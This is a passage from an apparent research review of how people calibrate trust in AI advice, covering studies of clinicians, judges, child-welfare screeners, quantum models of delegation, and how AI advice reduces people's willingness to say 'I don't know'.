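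In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right." If a hospital had required a written justification, many of them could presumably have found one in the video, whether or not it had influenced their decision.

Such a feeling may still have a real basis. The AI's highlighting sometimes flickered instead of staying on one spot, which may have indicated uncertainty. The highlighting was steady in 82% of the cases where endoscopists corrected a mistake after seeing it, but in only 38% of those where they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Discounting unsteady highlighting could therefore be sensible, although the 38% figure comes from a small number of cases.

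### Recent evidence from the courts

Studies of pretrial risk scores show that judges often override them, but provide less evidence on whether they are right to. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The assessment predicts whether people will return to court, and it recommended release without bail or supervision in 88% of cases. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

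Judges were less likely to follow the recommendation when defendants had previous convictions or no current address. The assessment already includes both factors, so a judge who treats a conviction as a special reason for caution is counting it twice, as the support worker did by citing the family background entry.

The overrides also differed by race. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the assessment recommended for release, judges released 43% of white people and 26% of Black people without conditions. The 17-point gap shrank to nine points after the researchers controlled for factors such as criminal history. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence in real decisions, but the judges may also have responded to details missing from the data.

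Goh and colleagues argue that judges should follow the assessment more often, partly because 90% of the people whom it recommended for release and judges then released attended every court date. That figure leaves out everyone the judges held, who may have been less likely to return. New York law also requires judges to consider some factors that the assessment omits, such as a history of using firearms. The researchers also could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation, so the disagreements they recorded may include cases where the judge never read it, rather than read it and discounted it.

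Judges may pay attention to a new score only for a while. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that introducing risk assessment in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months. Recommendations can also influence judges for reasons other than the information they contain. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows one has less to fear if the decision goes wrong.

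*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a randomised trial that provides the best defence of overriding AI advice. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, in only some of the trial's 1,891 cases. When they saw the score, they followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from when they did not see it. But the score alone misclassified more people than judges working alone did, and it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often. If the judges had always followed it, their decisions would probably have been worse.

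The override rate in that trial was higher than the 18% in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. The value of an override depends on how good the advice is, so a high override rate does not show that people are irrational. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that researchers still have little evidence about when overrides improve judges' decisions.

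### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A technical fault in a child-welfare system created an unplanned test of whether people can recognise bad advice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A risk assessment tool gave them a score for each call, but some scores were wrong because the tool had miscalculated information about the family's past contact with child-welfare services.

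The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could override it without understanding the tool, because they could still see the family's correct history in the data system, while the tool had effectively lost part of it. A worker who saw a low score next to a long record of earlier reports had a good reason to doubt the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use this result to argue against full automation. They acknowledge that human oversight does not always improve decisions, and that some people therefore want to automate such tasks completely. But a fully automated system would have acted on every wrong score, whereas the workers could override the tool, which reduced the harm it could do. The finding is about how often workers followed wrong scores, so it does not show that each override was right for the child.

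The call workers could check the score against a separate record of the facts behind it, while an endoscopist who doubted the AI could only look again at the same video.

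## How judging an AI output changes later trust

Employers may want to know what people think of an AI's advice, whether or not they follow it. Suppose the student support office requires workers to tick "agree" or "disagree" under each prediction before deciding whether to offer support. Ticking a box gives the worker no new information about the student or the system. But a worker who has just ticked "agree" may be more willing to leave similar cases to the system than one who only clicked "OK".

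An intermediate judgement is an opinion of an AI output that someone states explicitly before making a final decision. If intermediate judgements change trust, an organisation that asks its staff to record their opinion of an AI also influences that opinion.

### An experiment with annotated images

Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 192 people, of whom 43 were students at a graduate school for military officers and 149 were workers recruited online. Participants acted as imagery analysts and worked through 21 pictures in which an AI system had marked and labelled objects. Every picture was ambiguous in some way, or had overlapping labels that could hide details.

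The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice on each picture, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI in future. Delegating meant the AI would catalogue the image as marked, for faster processing. They had a fixed time for each rating, between 5 and 35 seconds, and could not move on sooner.

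The AI was a simulation, and only 48% of its answers were right. The researchers did not tell participants this. They said the answers came from several AI systems, so that participants would not try to learn how reliable a particular one was.

Humr and Canan report that people who had to agree or disagree with the AI's advice were more willing to delegate than people who only acknowledged it. They turned the ratings into probabilities by counting any rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate.

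| Time for the rating | Agreed with the AI | Delegated after agreeing | Delegated after disagreeing | Delegated, all who judged | Delegated, no judgement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.7097 | 0.5966 | 0.1389 | 0.4637 | 0.4118 | −0.0519 |
| 10 s | 0.8495 | 0.7089 | 0.2143 | 0.6344 | 0.6097 | −0.0247 |
| 15 s | 0.6231 | 0.6173 | 0.2143 | 0.4654 | 0.4559 | −0.0095 |
| 20 s | 0.6833 | 0.6042 | 0.2360 | 0.4875 | 0.4926 | +0.0050 |
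| 25 s | 0.8566 | 0.7225 | 0.2895 | 0.6604 | 0.6182 | −0.0422 |
| 30 s | 0.8327 | 0.7143 | 0.1556 | 0.6208 | 0.5941 | −0.0267 |
| 35 s | 0.7907 | 0.6716 | 0.1296 | 0.5581 | 0.5257 | −0.0324 |

A negative difference means that people who made no judgement delegated less often. The difference was negative at six of the seven timings and positive by half a percentage point at 20 seconds. On average, people delegated 55.6% of the time when they had made a judgement and 53.0% when they had not.

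### How much the experiment can show

A gap of 2.6 percentage points is small, and Humr and Canan do not report any significance tests. The 192 participants gave about 4,032 ratings, or 288 for each combination of group and timing. As a rough estimate, if all the ratings were independent, the difference between two sets of 288 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is larger than any difference in the table. Pooling the seven timings reduces the margin to about 3 points, still slightly more than the average gap. The true margins must be wider, because each person gave 21 ratings and a trusting person will tend to give high ones throughout.

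The probabilities in the table are therefore compatible with no effect, though the effect may still be real. Humr and Canan found larger differences when they set the cut-off at 50 or 60, so a test on the original ratings might give a clearer result.

They chose 75 as the cut-off because earlier studies suggested that people trust machines only when the machines are about 70–80% reliable. That reasoning is doubtful, since a machine's reliability and a person's willingness to delegate are different quantities, even though they use the same scale. But the choice did not inflate the result, because the lower cut-offs would have made it look stronger.

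Willingness to delegate is also an imperfect measure of trust. Humr and Canan treat delegation as "trust in action", but participants only said what they would do, and their answers had no consequences. An analyst might choose faster processing to clear a queue of images without expecting the AI to be right.

Judging the advice seems, if anything, to have made people more willing to delegate. If it did, it probably made their trust less well calibrated, because the AI was right only 48% of the time and they should have delegated to it less. Participants agreed with it about 76% of the time, so even if they accepted every right answer, they must also have accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

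### The law of total probability

Humr and Canan were interested in the difference between the groups because of a basic rule of probability. If D means that a person delegates and A means that the person agrees with the AI, the law of total probability is:

P(D) = P(A)P(D|A) + P(not A)P(D|not A)

P(D|A) is the probability that someone delegates, given that they agree. The formula adds the probability that they agree and delegate to the probability that they disagree and delegate.

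In an invented example, 100 support workers have to agree or disagree with a system's prediction. Of the 60 who agree, 70% are willing to delegate similar cases to the system, compared with 30% of the 40 who disagree.

P(D) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

Now suppose that another 100 workers see the same prediction without judging it, and 44 are willing to delegate. If they had silently agreed or disagreed in the same proportions as the first group, and then acted as that group did, about 54 would have delegated. Researchers in this field call the difference, 0.44 − 0.54 = −0.10, interference.

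They also call the difference in delegation between the groups a violation of the law of total probability. But the law applies to one population under one set of conditions, and their calculation compares different people under different conditions. In the group that made judgements, the law holds automatically, because 54% is the share of workers who delegated. The other group does not break the law either, since nobody recorded whether those workers agreed.

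Interference counts against the idea that people form the same opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, and that asking only reveals it. Anyone who adds an "agree or disagree" box to a form to monitor staff is relying on that idea.

Pollsters have long known that one answer can affect the next. Humr and colleagues cite a 1997 Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans. Half of the respondents heard a question about whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then the same question about Al Gore. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order, which made a difference of 15 percentage points.

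Researchers call two questions incompatible if the order in which people answer them affects the answers. *A Quantum Decision Approach for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) applies this idea to a person's own view of a case and an AI's view of it. If the two views are incompatible, the person cannot hold both in mind at once, and thinking about one first changes how they see the other.

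A computer's judgement may affect a person's decision in much the same way as their own judgement does. Humr and colleagues describe experiments in which participants sorted faces into good and bad before deciding whether to attack or withdraw. Their decisions differed from those they made without sorting the faces first. Decisions also differed from this baseline when a computer supplied the category, so the source of the label may matter less than having one.

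### What the quantum model adds

Humr and Canan explain interference with quantum probability theory, a set of rules that physicists developed for particles. Humr and colleagues state that using this mathematics does not assume any quantum process in the brain. Tull and Ozawa (2026) point out in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that an ordinary neural network could produce behaviour that these models describe.

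The model starts from amplitudes instead of probabilities. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability. When the worker has to agree or disagree, the model works out a probability for each route to delegating and adds the two, as the ordinary law does. When the worker does not have to answer, the model adds the amplitudes and then squares the total. This produces an extra term:

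P(D) = P(A)P(D|A) + P(not A)P(D|not A) + 2√[P(A)P(D|A) × P(not A)P(D|not A)] × cos θ

The angle θ determines how the two routes combine. If cos θ is positive, they reinforce each other and more people delegate. If it is negative, they partly cancel out, like two waves that meet out of step. In the invented example:

0.44 = 0.54 + 2√(0.42 × 0.12) × cos θ

0.44 ≈ 0.54 + 0.449 × cos θ

so cos θ ≈ −0.22. The same calculation for the 5-second ratings in the experiment gives about −0.20.

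On this account, a worker who has not answered has no definite opinion of the prediction. The worker is in a superposition, a state in which agreement and disagreement are both possible and both can influence what the worker does next. Answering leaves the worker with one definite opinion and removes the interference between the two possibilities. Humr and Canan say that the judgement "creates" an opinion rather than recording an existing one.

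The formula describes the gap in the invented example but does not predict it. Because cos θ can take any value from −1 to 1, the formula could have fitted any delegation rate from about 9% to 99%. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to fix θ in advance or estimate it from other data.

The simplest version of the model predicts that the probabilities of delegating after agreeing and after disagreeing will add up to 1. The invented numbers satisfy this (0.7 + 0.3), but in the experiment the sum at 5 seconds was only 0.74. Humr and Canan acknowledge the mismatch and move to a model with four states instead of two.

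### Simpler explanations

Classical models can explain why answering a question changes what somebody does next, so researchers do not need quantum mathematics. Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical model can fit essentially any data from a sequence of decisions, provided it allows an answer to change the person's state of mind. Interference rules out only the standard Bayesian models, in which answering leaves the state of mind unchanged. *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) similarly distinguishes showing that order effects exist from showing that they are "genuinely non-commutative".

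Commitment is an obvious possible explanation for the change. People like to appear consistent, so somebody who has said "I agree with the AI" may feel some pressure to keep supporting it. This alone could produce the numbers in the invented example. Suppose that 60 of the 100 workers who were not asked silently agreed with the system, and that 32 of them would delegate, as would 12 of the 40 who silently disagreed, for a total of 44. Having to say "agree" out loud might lead another ten of the 60 to delegate, raising the total to 54. Every worker in this example has a definite opinion throughout, and ordinary probability is enough to describe the result.

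People may also justify their answers after giving them. A worker who ticked "agree" in a hurry may later take the tick as evidence that they found the system convincing. Another possible explanation is that studying the annotations made participants more willing to delegate. They had to look at the picture before agreeing or disagreeing with the advice, but could acknowledge the advice without looking at anything. A neutral question about the picture might therefore have had the same effect.

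The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but a modified version could. If commitment is responsible, people who judge the AI's answer should then act in line with their judgement. Participants mostly agreed with the AI, so commitment would increase delegation on average. If the AI made obvious mistakes, most participants would disagree with it, and judging it should make them less willing to delegate. A third group could answer a question about the picture without judging the AI, which would test the effect of attention.

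Supporters of quantum models have tried to deal with the problem of consistency. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 people for an opinion on one issue, then on a related issue, then on the first issue again. For example, people rated President Obama's performance, then their satisfaction with the country, then Obama's performance again. The quantum model predicts that the middle question will unsettle the first opinion, but a person who wants to seem consistent would just repeat the earlier answer. To make repeating it harder, the researchers used a 0 to 100 scale and gave participants three-digit numbers to memorise during the task.

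Many answers changed, and for the average participant the changes had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Across 12 pairs of issues, the first opinion was less stable when it was less closely related to the opinion in the middle, as the model predicted. However, careless or noisy answers to the first question would also make the first opinion less stable and less closely related to the middle one, so the quantum model is not the only possible explanation for this pattern. Busemeyer and Wang themselves compare the model to "anchoring and adjustment", the familiar idea in psychology that people start from one figure and shift it when they get new information.

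Busemeyer and Wang's results are about political and social opinions. The evidence on AI advice comes mainly from Humr and Canan's experiment, which no independent group seems to have replicated. *Temporal Evolution of Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2023), a conference paper on the same subject, is from the same group. The 2025 article by Humr and colleagues restates the 2024 result without adding data.

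### Modelling trust from moment to moment

Quantum models may be more useful as descriptions of how trust changes over time. The usual alternative is a Markov model, in which a person's trust is always at a definite level, such as 6 out of 10, and moves up or down with fixed probabilities. Average trust tends to drift towards a stable value. In a quantum model, trust is spread over all the levels like a wave and settles on one only when somebody asks for a rating, and average trust can swing back and forth.

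Humr and Canan combine the two in what physicists call an open system, meaning a system that interacts with its surroundings:

dρ/dt = −i(1 − α)[H, ρ] + αL(ρ)

Here ρ describes the person's state of mind, H drives the quantum swings and L drives the Markov drift. The weight α runs from 0 (entirely quantum) to 1 (entirely Markov). Trust wavers at first and then settles as the person interacts with the AI. When Humr and Canan fitted the model to the average delegation ratings in their experiment, α was 0.21, so the quantum part dominates.

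This result is hard to interpret, because the model had five adjustable parameters and each group provided only seven averages. Humr and Canan also report the errors of the open-system model without a matching figure for a Markov model, so the published errors do not allow a comparison between the two. Humr and colleagues nevertheless later wrote that the experiment had shown that quantum probability describes behaviour better than Markov models.

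The timings may also be misleading. Delegation rose and fell as the time for the rating increased, with peaks at 10 and 25 seconds, but agreement with the AI peaked at the same two timings. Participants agreed or disagreed before they reached the timed rating, so the time limit can hardly have affected their agreement. More likely, different timings were paired with different pictures, and the AI's labels looked more convincing on some pictures than on others. If so, the model fitted differences between pictures as if they were changes in a person's mind.

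*A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2023) compared quantum and Markov models more directly by following the same people over many trials. Participants judged whether photographs of faces were real or AI-generated, then saw what they believed to be an AI's answer. They did this 560 times, rating the AI's reliability from 0 to 100 after every 28 trials.

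The researchers had programmed the supposed AI to agree with the participant in 75% of trials and disagree in the rest, whatever the right answer was. It did not analyse the photographs, so the ratings show how people respond to agreement and disagreement, regardless of how accurate the answers were.

According to the abstract, the quantum model predicted the ratings better than the Markov model. But the article presents results for only one of the seven participants, whom the researchers describe as representative. They tried various settings instead of formally fitting either model, and in the error figures they report, the Markov model had the lower error in two of the three set-ups.

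| Set-up | Markov error | Quantum error |
|---|---|---|
| All trust levels equally likely at the start | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Start based on the participant's first rating | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| As above, with an extra parameter in the quantum model | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Roeder and colleagues write that the extra parameter, which allows sudden jumps between very high and very low trust, improved the quantum model's predictions, but it raised the error from 0.92 to 1.28. They caution that a single error figure hides differences between the stages of the experiment. The participant's ratings fluctuated early on, which suited the quantum model, and later became steadier, which suited the Markov model. One person's ratings cannot show that this pattern is general, but finding it in other people would support an open-system model.

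The researchers also recorded the participant's brain activity and found a stronger response about 380 milliseconds after the AI's answer appeared when that answer disagreed with the participant's. They suggest that this may reflect disturbed trust. It could equally reflect surprise, because the brain tends to respond this way to many kinds of rare event, and agreement was three times as common as disagreement.

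*Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, used data from 34 participants. In the new model, trust rises after each agreement and falls after each disagreement. This is a sensible change, since the earlier model ignored what happened in each trial. The researchers fitted four parameters separately for each participant and concluded that the model predicted the ratings reasonably well.

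The quantum model's reasonably good performance is hard to judge without a baseline. The model restarts after each block from the rating the participant has just given, so even a rule that always predicts "the same as last time" might do quite well. A fair test would compare the quantum model with that rule and with a Markov model that also responds to each agreement and disagreement.

A model can produce swings in ratings without quantum mathematics. Suppose a person expects the AI to agree 75% of the time. Each agreement moves that expectation a tenth of the way towards 100%, and each disagreement moves it a tenth of the way towards 0%. Three disagreements in a row would lower it from 75% to about 55%. If they came at the end of a block, the person would give a low rating. If they came at the beginning, the expectation would have time to recover before the rating. Blocks with the same number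 of disagreements could therefore produce different ratings.

Other researchers have begun to model trust in terms of expectations. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* describes an online experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings made with AI). Some saw an AI's advice while deciding, and others saw it after an initial evaluation. The advice improved their performance, but its timing made no difference to how well they did.

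## Why trust fails to follow the AI's accuracy

If support workers found out how each student turned out, they could estimate the system's accuracy by counting how often its predictions came true. With enough cases, their trust should settle at about the right level. But a worker may put a wrong prediction down to bad luck, and may also give the system no credit for a right one, thinking "I could see that coming". The estimate then depends on which cases the worker counts.

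### How excuses distort the count

A simple model illustrates the problem. The numbers are hypothetical, and few people keep such a neat tally. Suppose a person has counted s successes and f failures, and estimates the AI's accuracy as:

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a few cases. It gives 50% before the person has seen any cases, and the extra 1 and 2 matter less as cases accumulate.

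Three people each watch an AI give the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| What the person does | Successes counted | Failures counted | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every answer | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Explains away 20 of the errors | 70 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Takes the credit for 40 of the successes | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |

The second person has an excuse for two-thirds of the errors, for example that a student left because of a sudden illness. The third believes they would have got 40 of the right answers without help.

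Now let q be the AI's true accuracy, e the share of errors that the person explains away and d the share of successes that they discount. In the long run, the estimate approaches:

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − e)]

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

estimated odds = true odds × (1 − d) / (1 − e)

Explaining away two-thirds of an AI's errors triples its apparent odds of being correct. True odds of 7 to 3 (70% accuracy) appear to be 7 to 1 (87.5%).

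Neither formula includes the number of cases, so more experience does not remove the error. After 1,000 answers, the second person would estimate 701/802, or 87.4%, and would be more confident in that estimate. If they treated their tally as a fair sample, they would put the AI's accuracy between about 79% and 94% after 100 answers, and between about 85% and 90% after 1,000. The true figure, 70%, is outside both ranges.

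The error in the estimate disappears only if e equals d. Someone who ignores half of the errors and half of the successes learns more slowly but ends up with the right overall figure. But they may still misjudge particular kinds of case. If all the errors they excuse concern part-time students, they will not learn that the system does badly with that group.

Excuses also make good and bad systems look more alike. A person who explains away two-thirds of all errors, and leaves those cases out of the count, will think a system that is right 60% of the time is right 82% of the time, and that a 90% system is right 96% of the time. The actual gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to about 15, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

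Some excuses are justified. If a clerk typed in the wrong grades, the failed prediction is poor evidence of how the system handles correct grades. But the worker should also leave out predictions that came true despite wrong grades. A worker who likes the system has more reason to investigate its failures than its successes, so even justified excuses can push e above d.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

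People who never learn the outcomes may judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. An early study by Lu and Yin (2021), cited in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025), found that when people had limited information about an AI's accuracy, how much they relied on it depended heavily on how often it agreed with them.

How good a guide is agreement? Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

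P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 70% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 90% | 66% | 82% |

The people who most need an AI's help learn the least about its accuracy from whether it agrees with them. An expert who is right 90% of the time could tell the two systems apart this way fairly quickly, but someone who is right 60% of the time would need hundreds of cases, and someone who is guessing would never manage it.

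People may also mistake shared errors for accuracy. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports that people rated a decision aid with human-like errors as more accurate, useful and predictable than one whose errors were unlike their own. Compared with an aid that made random errors, though, the human-like aid scored significantly higher only on predictability.

Organisations can make this mistake too. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) warns that an AI's measured performance can be misleading when developers score it against human decisions that may be wrong. If the staff in the support office follow the system in 90 of 100 cases and a manager scores it against their decisions, it will look 90% accurate whatever happened to the students. The paper recommends checking medical diagnoses with outside experts, or by following up with the patients, before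 training a model on the diagnoses.

### Noticing errors without feedback

A person who never learns the outcome can sometimes still spot a bad output by comparing it with the evidence. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters. Each person read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, along with an algorithm's suitability rating for each applicant. The rating was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Participants then gave their own ratings from 0 to 100.

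Participants noticed that something was wrong. Their ratings differed from the algorithm's by an average of 14.7 points when it was accurate and 26.9 points when it was not. But their opinion of the algorithm changed much less. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust at 2.97 when it was accurate and 2.53 when it was wrong about every applicant. Their ratings of its accuracy fell only from 2.72 to 2.51.

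Participants also said whether each output was what they had expected. In the statistical analysis, surprise accounted for the whole link between the algorithm's accuracy and people's trust in it. Trust again seems to depend on agreement, because an output will surprise people if it differs from their own reading of the CV. If so, a correct output that contradicts a mistaken reading would also reduce trust in the algorithm. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's output can be correct when it contradicts a person's expectations, but they did not test that case.

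The analysis has three weaknesses. Participants reported their surprise and their trust at the same time, so distrust of the algorithm may have led some of them to call its output unexpected. The researchers had registered a different hypothesis in advance and gave surprise its central role only while writing the article. They also measured accuracy against the average opinion of six graduate students.

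Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected each rating. When the rating was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. One chart, for example, showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV showed that it was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues expected people to compare the two and discover the error. Instead, people with charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people without them, while reporting that they understood the algorithm better. (The article gives p < 0.001 for the difference in the charts' effect between right and wrong ratings, but the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.007.)

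### Whether an AI gets credit for its successes

The third person in the model undervalued the AI by discounting its successes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) looked at how people judge an AI that visibly corrects a human expert.

In one experiment, 157 people played students choosing courses with help from a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first missed that the student had picked an invalid course. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check the schedule, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged the problem. All participants ended up with a valid schedule.

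The adviser's mistake lowered trust in the adviser even though it did no harm. Without AI, average trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. When the adviser used the AI to check, the averages were 83 and 67. But people who had watched the AI catch a mistake did not trust the AI significantly more than people who had seen no mistake did. After a mistake, people also rated the adviser and the AI as a team lower on two of three questions.

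Kim and colleagues conclude that people blamed the adviser without giving the AI corresponding credit. This fits the idea that people discount the AI's successes, but it also fits people counting each success fully. Each person saw a single interaction, and the AI was never wrong. Suppose a participant already expected the AI to be right nine times out of ten, as if they had seen nine successes and one failure. One more success would raise the estimate only from 90% to 91%, a change too small for any questionnaire to detect. Kim and colleagues also report Bayesian tests that favour there being no effect, but those tests compare the two ways of involving the AI and do not address whether correcting a mistake earns the AI trust.

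Correcting an AI may lead people to think less of it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants who gave a system feedback judged it less accurate than participants who did not, whether or not its performance had changed. Correcting errors may have made them more memorable than successes. By contrast, Humr and Canan found that people became slightly more willing to delegate when they stated whether they agreed with the AI, perhaps because they mostly did.

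### Early reliance and later errors

The model assumes that people notice every error before deciding whether to excuse it. But if they miss an error, they count it as a success. Somebody who misses 20 of the 30 errors and excuses none of the rest counts 90 successes and 10 failures, and estimates the AI's accuracy at 89%. This high estimate makes checking seem less worthwhile, so they may miss even more errors later.

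Nicolas Spatola's research suggests that the way an AI offers help can start this process. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. His summary for policymakers, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

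The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is or how obvious the errors were. Some loss of vigilance would also be reasonable, since nobody can check everything and a system's good record is a reason to check it less.

After a long record of success, even an unbiased person can be slow to notice that a system has got worse. Suppose somebody has seen 100 right answers in a row and, weighing every answer equally, estimates the system's accuracy at 99%. If an update then breaks the system and the next ten answers are all wrong, the estimate falls only to 90%. An estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result would fall to about 35%, but it would also swing after every run of bad luck.

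### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

People who know they cannot judge an answer can decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the five experiments with 3,132 people that TecnoAndroid described. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that an AI model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used was almost always wrong.

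In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time without AI, but only 6% and 3% of the time when they could consult it. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying they did not know.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
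|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the results were much the same as when people had to ask for it. In every row, people gave fewer right answers with AI than without it, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed.

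Putting money at stake helped a little. When people could lose money by being wrong, they consulted the AI less often and were right more often, but they were still too willing to answer. Under the payment rules, answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 3, the averages imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

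Only Study 2 measured confidence. With no money at stake, people without AI were right 28% of the time, and their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100. People with AI were right 10% of the time, and their average confidence was 75.9. If the scale is read as a probability, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated, while those with AI were overconfident by about 66 points. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the result with money at stake, but with no money at stake, confidence was about two and a half times as high with AI as without it.

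Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know it was unreliable. They presumably expected it to perform like other AI systems, which answer many factual questions correctly. Some newer models the researchers tried were often right about these films too, although all of them failed on the hardest question. Nobody told participants after each question whether they had been right, so they had no chance to learn that this AI was less reliable.

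The experiments therefore provide better evidence about case-by-case trust than about irrationality. People with a reasonable opinion of AI in general did not recognise the questions it was likely to get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" responses just as much. With such advice, answering more often would be right.

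Feedback might not have solved the problem either. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender, people who consulted an AI that made mistakes stayed more confident even after errors.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by how closely people follow the AI or by what they say in questionnaires, and the two methods can give different results. In the recruitment experiment, the bar charts kept people closer to the algorithm's wrong ratings, but people who saw the charts did not report more trust in the algorithm or rate it as more competent than people who didn't. A researcher who used only questionnaires would have concluded that the charts had no effect on trust.

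People's opinion of an AI can also change without affecting how they use it. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes an experiment in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an AI's reply. Those who waited longer rated the AI more favourably, apparently because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought, but they used it no differently. Qian and Wexler observed 76 software engineers taking a programming exam with and without Google's chatbot Bard, and also found that the effects on trust depended on whether trust was measured by the engineers' behaviour or by their own reports.

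One reason people's stated trust doesn't match their behaviour is that they answer a question such as "How much do you trust the algorithm?" with a general opinion, but decide whether to follow the AI one output at a time. A support worker may distrust the system overall and still follow it on a case that looks easy.

Behaviour also has causes other than trust. Hunsicker and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's number served as an anchor, so a low number may have pulled down ratings even among people who did not think the algorithm was good.

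People may not know how much they trust a system, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson gave. Someone who has explained away a system's error may sincerely report high trust, so their questionnaire score will reflect that excuse as well as their experience with the system. But questionnaires can also detect doubts that have not yet changed people's behaviour.

Henrique and Santos deal with the problem by using reliance as a stand-in for trust, on the grounds that nobody has a definitive measure of what people feel. They define a "trust calibration distance":

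T = reward from the best possible decisions − reward from the actual decisions

If each right answer earns one point, the person in the 100-case example scored 69, which is 31 points away from perfect calibration.

The measure is objective, but it counts any lost reward as a failure of trust. If another person never looked at the AI and got 69 answers right alone, the distance would again be 31. The measure also requires somebody to know the right answers, so it can't be used in the situations where people fall back on agreement.

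A study that records both people's trust ratings and their decisions can at least show where the two differ. To explain the difference, researchers would also need to know what each person answered before seeing the AI's advice and how accurate each output was.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

These measures all assume that an output is right or wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to many decisions where that assumption fails.

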